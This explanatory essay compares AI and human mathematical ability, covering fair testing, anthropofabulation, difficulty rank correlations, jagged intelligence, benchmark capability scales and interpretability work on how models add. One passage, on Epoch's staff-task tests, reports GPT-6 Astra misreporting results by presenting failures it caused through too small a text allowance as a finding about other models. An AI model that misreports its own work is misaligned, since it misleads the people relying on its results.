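Hardly anyone adds like this, but the method works for every pair of numbers with a total below 105, including pairs new to the machine. Also tracking remainders after division by 11 extends the method to totals below 1,155. By Millière and Rathkopf's test of generality, this machine can add but a table of memorised sums cannot, even though both give the same answers for every pair in the table. So whether a system has an ability depends partly on its mechanism, but not on whether that mechanism resembles the human one.

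One could object that people are the right standard for judging AI, since human thought is the only undisputed case of thinking with language, and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for rather than as conditions that every mind must meet. They think researchers should revise this guide as they learn how models work.

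### Fair tests

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to distinguish missing abilities from hidden ones. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. But when experimenters showed babies objects resting on a surface or floating in mid-air, they stared longer at the floating ones, as though surprised. The babies did expect unsupported objects to fall, and may have dropped their toys only because they could not control their hands well.

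Firestone recommends similar care with machines, such as giving them human limitations. Image-recognition programs were known for calling a picture of a cat a dog after changes too small for people to see. Researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several such programs and looked for changes that would still fool them. The changes that worked made the cat look somewhat like a dog to people too, and people shown the picture for only a moment called it a dog.

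Researchers can also make the comparison fairer by giving people the machine's limitations. Some programs confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "meaningless pattern". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels, the participants' choices matched the program's more often than chance would predict.

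Sometimes a fair test has to use different materials for people and networks. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply below a certain patch size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, but the experimenters had chosen those patches to suit people. On patches chosen to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped just as sharply, so the gradual decline was not evidence of a fundamental difference.

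Firestone also mentions programs that could solve college-level mathematics problems but failed on 1+1+1+1+1+1+1. A similar comparison might show people a long row of ones for half a second and ask for the total. If they also did badly, the program's failure would be better evidence that it loses its place in a row of identical symbols than that it doesn't understand addition.

Fair tests can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with human parents and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar. For machines, Firestone cites a study in which nine image-recognition networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. All nine performed at or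 near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain this, and even ducklings can tell same from different. Firestone concludes that this was a real difference between people and networks of that design.

### The idealised human

A comparison can also be unfair because it overestimates people. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) traces this inflated view of human ability, called anthropofabulation, to introspection and cultural tradition, which portray human thought as rational and independent of its surroundings. Psychologists who held this view overlooked how much help their human subjects were getting. In some experiments, children sat on the lap of someone they knew, while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas.

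Buckner finds the same bias in the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do, because critics tend to undercount human experience. The gap does look large in Go. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. But critics might count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example, even though human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in that time. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner puts the fair count for those ten minutes in the tens of thousands.

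This estimate is rough, and counting thousands of nearly identical views separately is generous, although networks do learn more from successive frames of video than from single pictures. The correction also helps less with Go, where AlphaGo played at least 2,000 times as many games as Lee. To close that gap, Lee would have had to mentally replay each of his games a great many times.

Buckner cites research which found that real students rely on perception and pattern-matching more than one would expect when they produce mathematical demonstrations. This sets them apart from the idealised mathematician, who derives everything from definitions and never makes a sign error. The claim that a machine is only matching patterns is therefore a poor reason to say that it does mathematics in an unhuman way. But anthropofabulation, the habit of comparing machines with idealised people, cannot explain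 every unfavourable comparison. Ordinary adults can count a few blocks, so a machine that cannot is worse than real people at this task.

### "Artificial general cleverness"

In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote on Mastodon that he doubted genuine artificial general intelligence was within reach of the tools of the time, but thought "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. By this he meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. These means may involve chance or brute-force computation, may be ungrounded or fallible, and may be either impossible to interpret or traceable to similar tricks in the training data. He did not think such results came from any true "intelligence", however useful they were. He compared the effect to a magic trick, which can lose its wonder once people learn how it works.

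Tao makes two separate claims in his post. He says that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but are much less closely connected in AI. This is a claim about how abilities combine, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel could agree with it. He also says that AI methods fall short of true intelligence, which is a judgement that they are deficient.

Buckner warns against this use of "true", "real" and "genuine", which he regards as honorifics whose requirements a critic can change at will. For example, some critics of neural networks held that "real" learners must be able to demonstrate what they have learned from formal definitions, as a student can by proving a theorem, but this would imply that children do not really learn to walk. Tao's post is open to the same complaint because it does not define intelligence. Human mathematicians also have several of the features he lists.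 They are fallible, try things at random, borrow tricks from papers they have read, and often cannot explain where an idea came from.

"Ad hoc" is the most useful term on his list because it can be tested. If a model solves one problem with a trick but fails on close variants, its method is narrow, like a table of memorised sums. The description is wrong if the same approach works across the variants, however odd the approach looks. "Ungrounded" would need a similar test before it could count as evidence.

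Eleven months after the post, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. This does not refute Tao, because he defined cleverness by how results are reached, not by how difficult they are, though the word now sounds like faint praise. His practical advice is also compatible with the proof. He suggested treating AI tools as random generators of sometimes clever ideas and using strict checks to filter out the bad ones. That is sensible for any source that produces both brilliant ideas and elementary mistakes, whether or not it is intelligent.

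### When "different" becomes an excuse

The main objection to "different, not deficient" is that it can excuse any failure, so no result could disprove it and the claim has no content. When a model proves a theorem, its defenders credit it with ability, but when it cannot count, they say that its intelligence is strange or that the test was unfair.

Some defenders accuse the sceptics, in turn, of making their position immune to evidence. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, argues this in *The Mimicry Trap*. He describes critics who accept that a performance was good but dismiss it as imitation because of who or what produced it. His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston. Printers refused to publish her poems in 1772 because they did not believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her and confirmed that she had,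 but Thomas Jefferson still dismissed the poems as "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the errors of reasoning, not the moral stakes.

Gilestro sees the same pattern in reactions to AI. People treated chess as a test of intelligence until Deep Blue won, then called it mere calculation. They did the same with Go and the bar exam. Critics also describe a model's learning as "contamination" by its training data, though nobody discounts a lawyer's knowledge because she got it from books. Gilestro's checklist for such arguments includes what evidence would change the critic's mind and whether the critic would apply the same standard to people. He wants both sides to set their criteria in advance.

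These questions count against anyone who calls a model's proof "mere imitation" without saying what a real one would require. But the argument has weak points. Jefferson's remark disparages the poems themselves, so it is an awkward example of praising a performance while denying the ability behind it. Dropping a test after a machine passes it can also be fair. Deep Blue could only play chess, which showed that playing chess well does not require general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rule against inferring broad abilities from a single success supports that conclusion.

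Gilestro also calls the contamination objection unfalsifiable, because critics can always suppose that a problem was somewhere in the training data. Yet he praises researchers who checked for contamination. They ran a system built on Google's Gemini on 700 of Erdős's open conjectures, obtained five correct and seemingly new solutions, and searched the model's reasoning for signs that it had retrieved them. Researchers can also test for contamination by comparing a model's scores on older and newer problems, as they have with GPT-4 and programming. Gilestro argues, too, that models cannot simply be memorising, since one with 140 gigabytes of weights is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text it learned from. A model that size cannot store all of the text, but it could still have stored the answer to a particular problem.

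He is also inconsistent about arguments from mechanism. His checklist treats it as a warning sign when critics argue from how a system works instead of what it does, but he relies on studies of how networks work to show that they do more than memorise. He grants that the objection that machines may get right answers for the wrong reasons has "genuine force", but replies that people do not have to prove that they succeeded for the right reasons. Machines are far more likely than people to have memorised the answers, which is a good reason to ask more of them.

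The weakest part of Gilestro's case is his treatment of errors. He attributes the miscounted r's in "strawberry" to tokens and concludes that the mistake shows a limit of the model's architecture, not a failure of understanding. He compares it to people's inability to work out 347 × 892 instantly. The explanation may be right, but every error a system makes depends in some way on how the system works. If that excuses an error, then no error can count as a failure of understanding, and Gilestro has broken his own rule about fixing criteria in advance.

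Blaming a model's failure on the form of its input is worth taking seriously once the explanation makes a prediction that could fail. If tokens are the problem, a model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" should count them correctly when the letters are separated by spaces. If it still gets them wrong, tokens are not the whole explanation, and it is more likely that the model counts badly. Similarly, someone who blames poor image recognition for a model's mistakes about blocks in a picture should expect it to do well when given a written list of the blocks' positions, and should say beforehand what score would count as doing well. Nim Chimpsky's teachers ran this kind of test. They removed the obstacle that might have explained his failure, and he still failed.

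## Which problems are hard for AI and which for people

Researchers can give people and language models the same large set of problems and compare which ones each group gets wrong. If models are simply better or worse at mathematics than people, the order of difficulty should be much the same for both.

### A worked example

Suppose a group of adults and two language models attempt six problems, and each model tries every problem many times. The table gives invented percentages of wrong answers.

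| Problem | People | Weaker model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count nine blocks in a drawing | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Count the r's in a misspelled word | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Add two three-digit numbers | 8 | 30 | 1 |
| Find a price after a 15 percent discount | 25 | 60 | 3 |
| Solve a quadratic equation | 60 | 85 | 2 |
| Prove that there are infinitely many primes | 95 | 99 | 5 |

The weaker model makes more errors than people on every problem, but the order of difficulty is the same, as "lesser" predicts. The uneven model is far better than people at the proof and far worse at the blocks, the kind of mismatch "different" predicts.

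Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of difficulty for AI matches the order for people. Each order ranks the n problems from 1 (fewest errors) to n (most errors). If d is the difference between a problem's two ranks, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of d² over all problems) / (n(n² − 1)). It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

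For the weaker model, every difference in rank is 0, so the correlation is 1. The uneven model's ranks, in table order, are 6, 5, 1, 3, 2 and 4, while people's are 1 to 6. The differences are 5, 3, 2, 1, 3 and 2, and their squares add up to 52, so the correlation is 1 − 312/210, or about −0.49.

The correlation depends on how the problems rank in difficulty, not on the number of errors. A model that beat people on every problem would still have a correlation of 1 with them if its errors ranked the problems in the same order. A high correlation therefore supports the single-scale view whether the model or people make fewer errors.

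A low correlation is harder to interpret. Suppose a model agrees with people about the order of five of the problems but finds the blocks hardest. That one problem lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.14, and the cause might just be poor image recognition. Chance also lowers the correlation when the model and the people each make only a few attempts at each problem. Two groups of people, such as schoolchildren and accountants, would not agree perfectly either. The fairest test is therefore whether models agree with people less than groups of people agree with each other.

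### Three studies from 2024

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared how hard people found a set of questions with the errors that several generations of models from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project made on them. IBM's *Large(r) language models* lists the tasks as addition, vocabulary, geography, and basic and advanced science.

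Questions that were easy for people were generally also easy for the models, which supports the single-scale view. But newer models had improved most on the hard questions and still made mistakes on easy ones. For example, models that seemed able to add 50-digit numbers could get 3913 + 92 wrong. Users therefore could not safely stop checking answers, even on the easiest questions.

A student who improves usually stops making mistakes on easy material first, so this was an odd way to improve. But it could happen even if models and people found the same questions hard. A model that slipped at random on 3 percent of all questions would make some errors at every level of difficulty, but its other mistakes would still make its total error rate higher on questions people find harder.

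After the paper came out, Zhou and colleagues posted dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the errors still occurred, but not how often. Humanity's First Exam gives a better idea of how common they were in late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the best models, gave inconsistent or wrong answers to about 41 of the exam's 544 easy questions.

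In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used the fact that models learn by predicting text to predict where they would fail. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that a shift of thirteen turns "cat" into "png". The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones that were no more complex. For example, it was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

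People also find familiar things easier, and someone decoding a cipher by hand will guess the end of a likely sentence. But a careful person who knows the rule can also decode an unlikely message, though more slowly. When the same researchers tested o1, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length, it did much better on the rare tasks but was still more accurate when the answer was likely. Training on problems with checkable answers should weaken this effect, because it rewards correct answers however unlikely they are as text.

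*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Models' scores varied from version to version and tended to fall when the numbers changed. This suggests that the models had partly memorised the originals, which came from a widely used public test.

The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to problems, which lowered some models' scores by up to 65 percent. In an example from The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but a model that subtracts them gets 185.

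This is a serious fault in a system people rely on for arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence that AI and people find different problems hard. Nearly every number in a school word problem matters, so pupils also learn to use them all. The altered problems would show a difference only if people lost fewer marks on them than models did.

Some later models are just as sensitive to wording. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question about complex numbers that Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, answered correctly. The model was then given seven versions with the same mathematical content, including a Chinese translation, a dialogue, and one with the options in a table. It got two right, chose the same wrong option three times, and twice gave no readable answer. A mathematician who could solve the original would be very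 unlikely to fail because the options were in a table. However, this is one example from a small model, so it is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

### Correlations on contest problems

Bao and colleagues also made the comparison in the worked example on a larger scale. They gave eight models 500 problems from each of two collections, HARP and a set from the American Mathematics Competitions, and measured each problem's difficulty for models by the share of models that got it wrong. The rank correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for people was 0.354 for HARP and 0.535 for the competition set.

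If difficulty follows a bell curve for both people and models, a correlation of 0.535 means that in about 69 percent of pairs of problems, the one that is harder for people is also harder for models. A correlation of 0.354 lowers this to about 62 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. Difficulty for people is therefore a better-than-chance but poor predictor of difficulty for models.

With only eight models, each problem's difficulty could take just nine values, which probably made the agreement look weaker than it was. All eight models were freely downloadable, the largest had 70 billion weights, and they were far from the strongest available in 2026.

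*RIDE* (2025) finds a correlation of −0.515 between the average accuracy of models and difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics. The correlation is negative because accuracy falls as difficulty rises, and it is about as strong as the one on the competition set. But the ratings record how hard people consider a problem, which is not quite the same as how often they fail it. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds weaker agreement. On most of its sets of questions, which cover other subjects too, several human-based measures of difficulty had little or no positive correlation with difficulty for models.

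The most detailed human data come from the Kangaroo contest, an international mathematics competition for schoolchildren. *M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026) compares several models from 2025 with more than 68,000 participants aged 10 to 18 in Catalonia, using results for each problem. The 114 problems are grouped into eight levels by school grade, and within each level the paper correlates pupils' accuracy with each model's.

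The correlations were scattered around zero. They ranged from −0.54 to 0.44 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, and from −0.44 to 0.92 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Torres-Camps and colleagues suggest that models and pupils may reason in fundamentally different ways when they solve problems.

That conclusion goes too far. Each level had only about 14 problems, and with so few, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.5 in either direction. The average over the eight levels is more informative. It is about −0.12 for Gemini and 0.08 for Claude, which would be unlikely if the true agreement were as strong as on the American competition problems. So agreement within a level does seem to have been weak. But a different order of difficulty does not by itself show different reasoning. A pupil who had lost her glasses would also struggle with different problems than her classmates,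 even if she reasoned as they did.

Models' difficulty with reading figures explains part of the mismatch. Pupils found problems with figures easier than problems with text alone, while every capable model found them harder. On text-only problems, models tended to be less accurate at higher levels, as one would expect from how hard people find them. On problems with figures, most models did better at the higher levels. Torres-Camps and colleagues found that the figures for younger children mainly tested visual understanding, while those for older pupils illustrated questions that a solver could often answer by reasoning abstractly from the text.

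This had the odd result that the models' lead was smallest over the youngest children, whose tests had more problems with figures. Working in English, Gemini would have beaten about 87 percent of participants at the lowest level and 99.9 percent at some of the higher ones. Claude rose from the 72nd percentile at the lowest level to above the 99th at higher ones.

The Kangaroo results meet one condition for a difference of profile, because they concern a whole type of task that is easy for people and hard for models. The mismatch must also persist in newer models. The best models still had trouble counting blocks in November 2026, but the models tested on the contest are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better with diagrams in general.

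### Jagged intelligence

This unevenness is usually called "jagged intelligence". In an essay of that title in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that people who are good at one kind of task are often good at similar tasks, while AI systems do extremely well on some problems and fail unexpectedly on others much like them. She cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a fundamental problem.

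Whether abilities look jagged depends partly on the order of the tasks. In the worked example, people's error rates rise smoothly down the table because it lists the problems from easiest to hardest for people. If it listed them by difficulty for the uneven model, people's error rates would be 8, 60, 25, 95, 5 and 3, and people would look jagged. Whether abilities look jagged also depends on which tasks are considered similar, because two problems that are alike to a person can be very different to a network.

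This reply does not work for logically equivalent problems. Adding a remark about small kiwis leaves the answer unchanged for any solver, human or not. If a system solves one version and fails the other, its answers are inconsistent with each other, and that is a fault however the tasks are listed.

Some failures on "similar" tasks do come from differences in what the network receives. For example, many models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry". The network receives each token as a code number from a fixed list, say 4521 for "straw" and 9130 for "berry". These numbers don't show how the tokens are spelled, so the network has to learn each spelling from other text, such as word lists and discussions of spelling. To count the r's, it must retrieve both spellings and add the one r in "straw" to the two in "berry". If it retrieves only the double r in "berry", it answers two, a mistake many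 models made.

People do something comparable when they hear "eighty-eight" and have to say how many closed loops the number has when written in digits. They know the number, but they have to remember what an 8 looks like before they can count the four loops.

The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" became famous in 2024. According to Li, newer models began to answer it correctly but still sometimes failed on similar questions, and some could count the r's in the correct spelling but not in a deliberate misspelling. "Strawberrry", for example, has four r's. The extra letter may change how the program splits the word, and a model that has only learned "three" as the answer to a well-known question will get it wrong. A correct answer for "strawberry" is therefore poor evidence that a model can count letters.

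Counting letters is hard for models and easy for literate people because models process text as tokens, which often contain several letters. The difference is real, but its cause is rather mundane. Tokens do not explain why models miscount blocks in a picture, and they give no reason to think that models use strange methods in algebra.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, thinks the unevenness has changed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" a machine that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but says it still falls well behind people in important areas. He adds that the jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors". This is one experienced user's impression of one model. The block-counting results suggest that simple errors still happen, but less often, though someone who uses a model for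 writing and analysis might seldom see one.

Ability in advanced mathematics might also be uneven. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that mathematicians invent in several distinct ways and that ability in one does not carry over to the others. Some problems require finding an object, such as a counterexample or a larger set with a certain property. Many of the best-known results from AI systems such as AlphaEvolve were of this kind. Other problems require a new concept. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula in radicals solves all equations of the fifth degree. Some of these equations can still be solved in radicals, but no list of examples could explain which ones. Évariste Galois explained this by associating each equation with a group of permutations of its solutions,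 which helped create group theory.

Gangloff thinks that current models search through and recombine existing ideas, and that if this is all they do, they cannot in principle invent new kinds of concept. He leaves open whether this is all they do, and bases his view on the pattern of results up to August 2026. The argument also needs a comparison with people, because very few mathematicians ever invent anything like group theory. The pattern of results has since changed. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many numbers, so no single example could prove it. Proving it does not necessarily require a new concept, but it is a different kind of achievement from finding a larger set.

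### A single factor behind many benchmarks

There is also strong evidence that an AI model's abilities are related. Models that score well on one benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, tend to score well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, studied a group of models and found that one statistical factor, which gives each model a single number, accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the models' scores on several benchmarks.

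Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this regularity to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), an S-shaped curve. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, close to 0 when its capability is much lower, and close to 100 when it is much higher. The slope determines how fast scores rise in between. They chose the values of C, D and α that best fit the 1,324 scores in the data.

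Ho and colleagues estimated C at 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.1 and slope 2, the formula predicts scores of about 27 percent for GPT-4 and 75 percent for GPT-5. Because many models had been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the researchers could compare two models that had no benchmark in common.

The fit was good, with an average R² of 0.81 (1 means perfect prediction) for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Estimated capability also predicted a different measure, how long people need for the programming and similar tasks that a model can complete, with an R² of 0.85. Ho and colleagues assumed that one number fully describes a model because this was simple, but they wrote that it is "of course not the case". Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used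 images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

The research group Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index covers programming, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent, and its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

This regularity can hold even if Mitchell is right that skill at one task does not predict skill at others in AI, because the two claims concern different levels of detail. A benchmark score is an average over hundreds of questions, so it can be predictable even when a model's failures on particular questions are not, just as an insurer can predict the number of car accidents in a city without knowing who will crash.

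The size of the factor also depends on which models the data include. If children aged 5 to 15 took tests of reading, arithmetic and drawing, the older children would do better on all three, so one factor would explain most of the variation. This would hardly show that reading and drawing are the same ability. Data on AI models similarly combine small, old systems with large, recent ones that had more training of almost every kind, so the factor may largely measure the amount and quality of a model's training.

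Differences between abilities are easier to see among the strongest models, whose overall scores are close. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 on the Epoch index and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On the software engineering version of the index, Fable leads with 167 to Astra's 164.

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing charts. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each score is the percentage of requirements for a human employee that the model's work met, so 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. In October the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22 percent of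 the runs gave no answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

A month later, their successors also shared the top of the index, but on hand-graded work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). An employer who relied on the index would have expected the two to be equally useful. The tasks come from one organisation and cover a few types of work, so the gap might be smaller or even reversed elsewhere. That would support the same conclusion, because the ranking of the two models would then depend on the work.

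### Where people would fall on the scale

Even a perfect common factor among models would not show that the same factor describes people. Among snakes, length and weight go together, so one number for size predicts both quite well. A tortoise is as long as a small snake but as heavy as a large one, so no single value of that number predicts both its length and its weight.

The same can happen with tests. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a small, a medium and a large model score 20, 60 and 95 out of 100 on proofs and 40, 50 and 60 on counting. The models come in the same order on both tests, so one number can rank them. An adult who scores 10 on proofs and 99 on counting is below the smallest model on one test and above the largest on the other. Ho and colleagues' method would still produce a value of C for the adult from these scores, but any value would predict at least one of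 them badly.

This method could therefore test the single-scale view. Researchers would give people the same benchmarks, fit a value of C for each group of people, and check whether the predictions were much less accurate for people than for models. People's scores on different mental tests also rise and fall together, but finding a common factor in them would not be enough to show that people and models share a scale, because two populations can each have a common factor and still differ in which tasks are easy.

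Whether the strongest models rank above or below people already depends on the task. FrontierMath is a benchmark whose problems range from undergraduate to research level, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part. Hardly any of Epoch's employees could be expected to match that. Yet none of the six models that Hong tested in November met the standard for those employees on any of the work tasks. The employees would therefore rank well below the best models on FrontierMath but above them on their own work.

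## How models calculate inside, compared with how people do

To tell whether models and people solve problems by the same steps, researchers have to examine the steps themselves, not just which problems each finds harder. So far, they have done this mostly for addition.

### Tracing a calculation

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, about 4,000 in the model GPT-J. Each layer of the model then changes these lists. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, while neurons respond to patterns within a single list and add to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) defines a circuit as a small set of these components that together carry out a specific function.

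Researchers can read all of a model's internal numbers, but a pattern they notice may have no effect on the answer, so they also change the numbers and see what happens. In activation patching, they run the model on "36 + 59 =" and save its internal numbers. They then run it on "21 + 59 =" and replace the numbers at one place with the saved ones. If the answer moves from 80 towards 95, that place holds information about the first number in the sum. They can also disable a component, such as by setting its output to zero, and see which answers go wrong.

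In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model was not only recalling a memorised answer but also using Texas as an intermediate step, alongside a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

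### Addition by waves

The most complete explanation of how a model calculates concerns clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 7 = 4. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny one-layer network only on sums of this kind, with 113 numbers instead of 12. Its training data contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums, with their answers. Without being given a method, the network learned one that places the numbers on circles.

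An ordinary clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. Together they make 480 degrees, which is one full turn and another 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

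sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9 o'clock, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7 o'clock. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5. The second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 120 degrees.

To turn this point into an answer, the network gives every candidate c a score of cos(a + b − c), which is 1 if the candidate's angle matches and lower if it doesn't. Here 4 scores 1, but 3 and 5 score 0.87, so a little noise could produce the wrong answer. A second circle, on which each hour is 150 degrees, solves this problem. On it, 9 + 7 and 4 still fall at the same point, but 3 and 5 are far away from it.

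| Candidate answer | Score at 30 degrees an hour | Score at 150 degrees an hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

As c varies, each column of scores rises and falls like a wave. The waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. The network used five circles, each with 113 numbers on it. Neighbouring points on a circle are about 3 degrees apart, so the closest wrong answer on any one circle scores more than 0.998.

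The interventions make this explanation convincing. Removing any one of the five waves from the network's output made its predictions clearly worse. Removing everything except the five waves improved the predictions, which would be hard to explain if the waves were a by-product of some other method. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single wave.

People don't add in their heads by multiplying cosines, so this is a good candidate for a difference of method. The underlying idea is more familiar, though, as *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) likens the method, which researchers call the Clock, to the way people read a clock. It also reports that some networks trained on the same task learn an alternative called the Pizza, which works from half the combined angle. Even for this one task, there is no single machine method to compare with the human one.

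### Circles inside language models

A network trained only on sums might learn a method that a general language model would not. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) therefore examined three models trained on general text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models answered between 77 and 98 percent of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 correctly.

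All three models represented numbers on something like a spiral staircase. A number's height on the staircase depends on its size, and its position around the staircase repeats at regular intervals. The best description needed four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle of 10, for example, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9, so their sum is at 5. On the circle of 100, the sum is at 95, which gives its approximate size.

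If all four circles counted equally, the right answer to 36 + 59 would score 4 by the same formula as before. The neighbouring answers 94 and 96 would score about 1.1, because the small circles separate them from 95. But 85 and 105 would score about 3.8, since they differ from 95 only on the circle of 100. Noise should therefore tend to produce errors of ten. A person who forgets to carry also gets 85, so that mistake would be weak evidence about the method. An answer of 105 would be stronger evidence, because forgetting to carry never makes a sum too large.

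Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the models' internal values with the ones their spiral formula predicted, and the models added almost as well as before. Removing the spiral from GPT-J did about as much damage as removing everything the model had stored about the number. They also found that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the spiral position of the sum, and later layers turn that position into an answer.

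The researchers could not isolate how the neurons get from the positions of the two numbers to the position of their sum. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but they have not shown this, and the word "trigonometry" in their title depends on it. The spiral also described less well how the models handled some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations.

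Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the circles to decimal digits. The last digit of a number repeats every ten numbers and the last two digits repeat every hundred, so writing 95 as a 9 and a 5 also splits it into repeating parts. People and models may both split numbers this way because it is more accurate than judging size alone. *A geometric calculator*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, describes similar parallel sums in a model working out a month. To add 6 and 8, the model uses several circles at once. On the circle that repeats every 5, 6 and 8 fall at positions 1 and 3, which add to 4. On the circle that repeats every 10, 6 and 8 also add to 4. Together with the positions on the other circles, these represent 14.

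The method probably also depends on how numbers reach the model. In the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, every number in these sums was a single token. Other models receive each digit separately and need a further method to combine them. *Clustering and Alignment* cites work by Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez on networks trained to add long numbers. These networks handled the digits in parallel streams and used different procedures for different positions, which is closer to column addition. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) copied the weights of a six-digit adding network into a larger network, which they then trained mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied circuits for both addition and subtraction. A neural network therefore does not have to use circles.

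### A bag of heuristics

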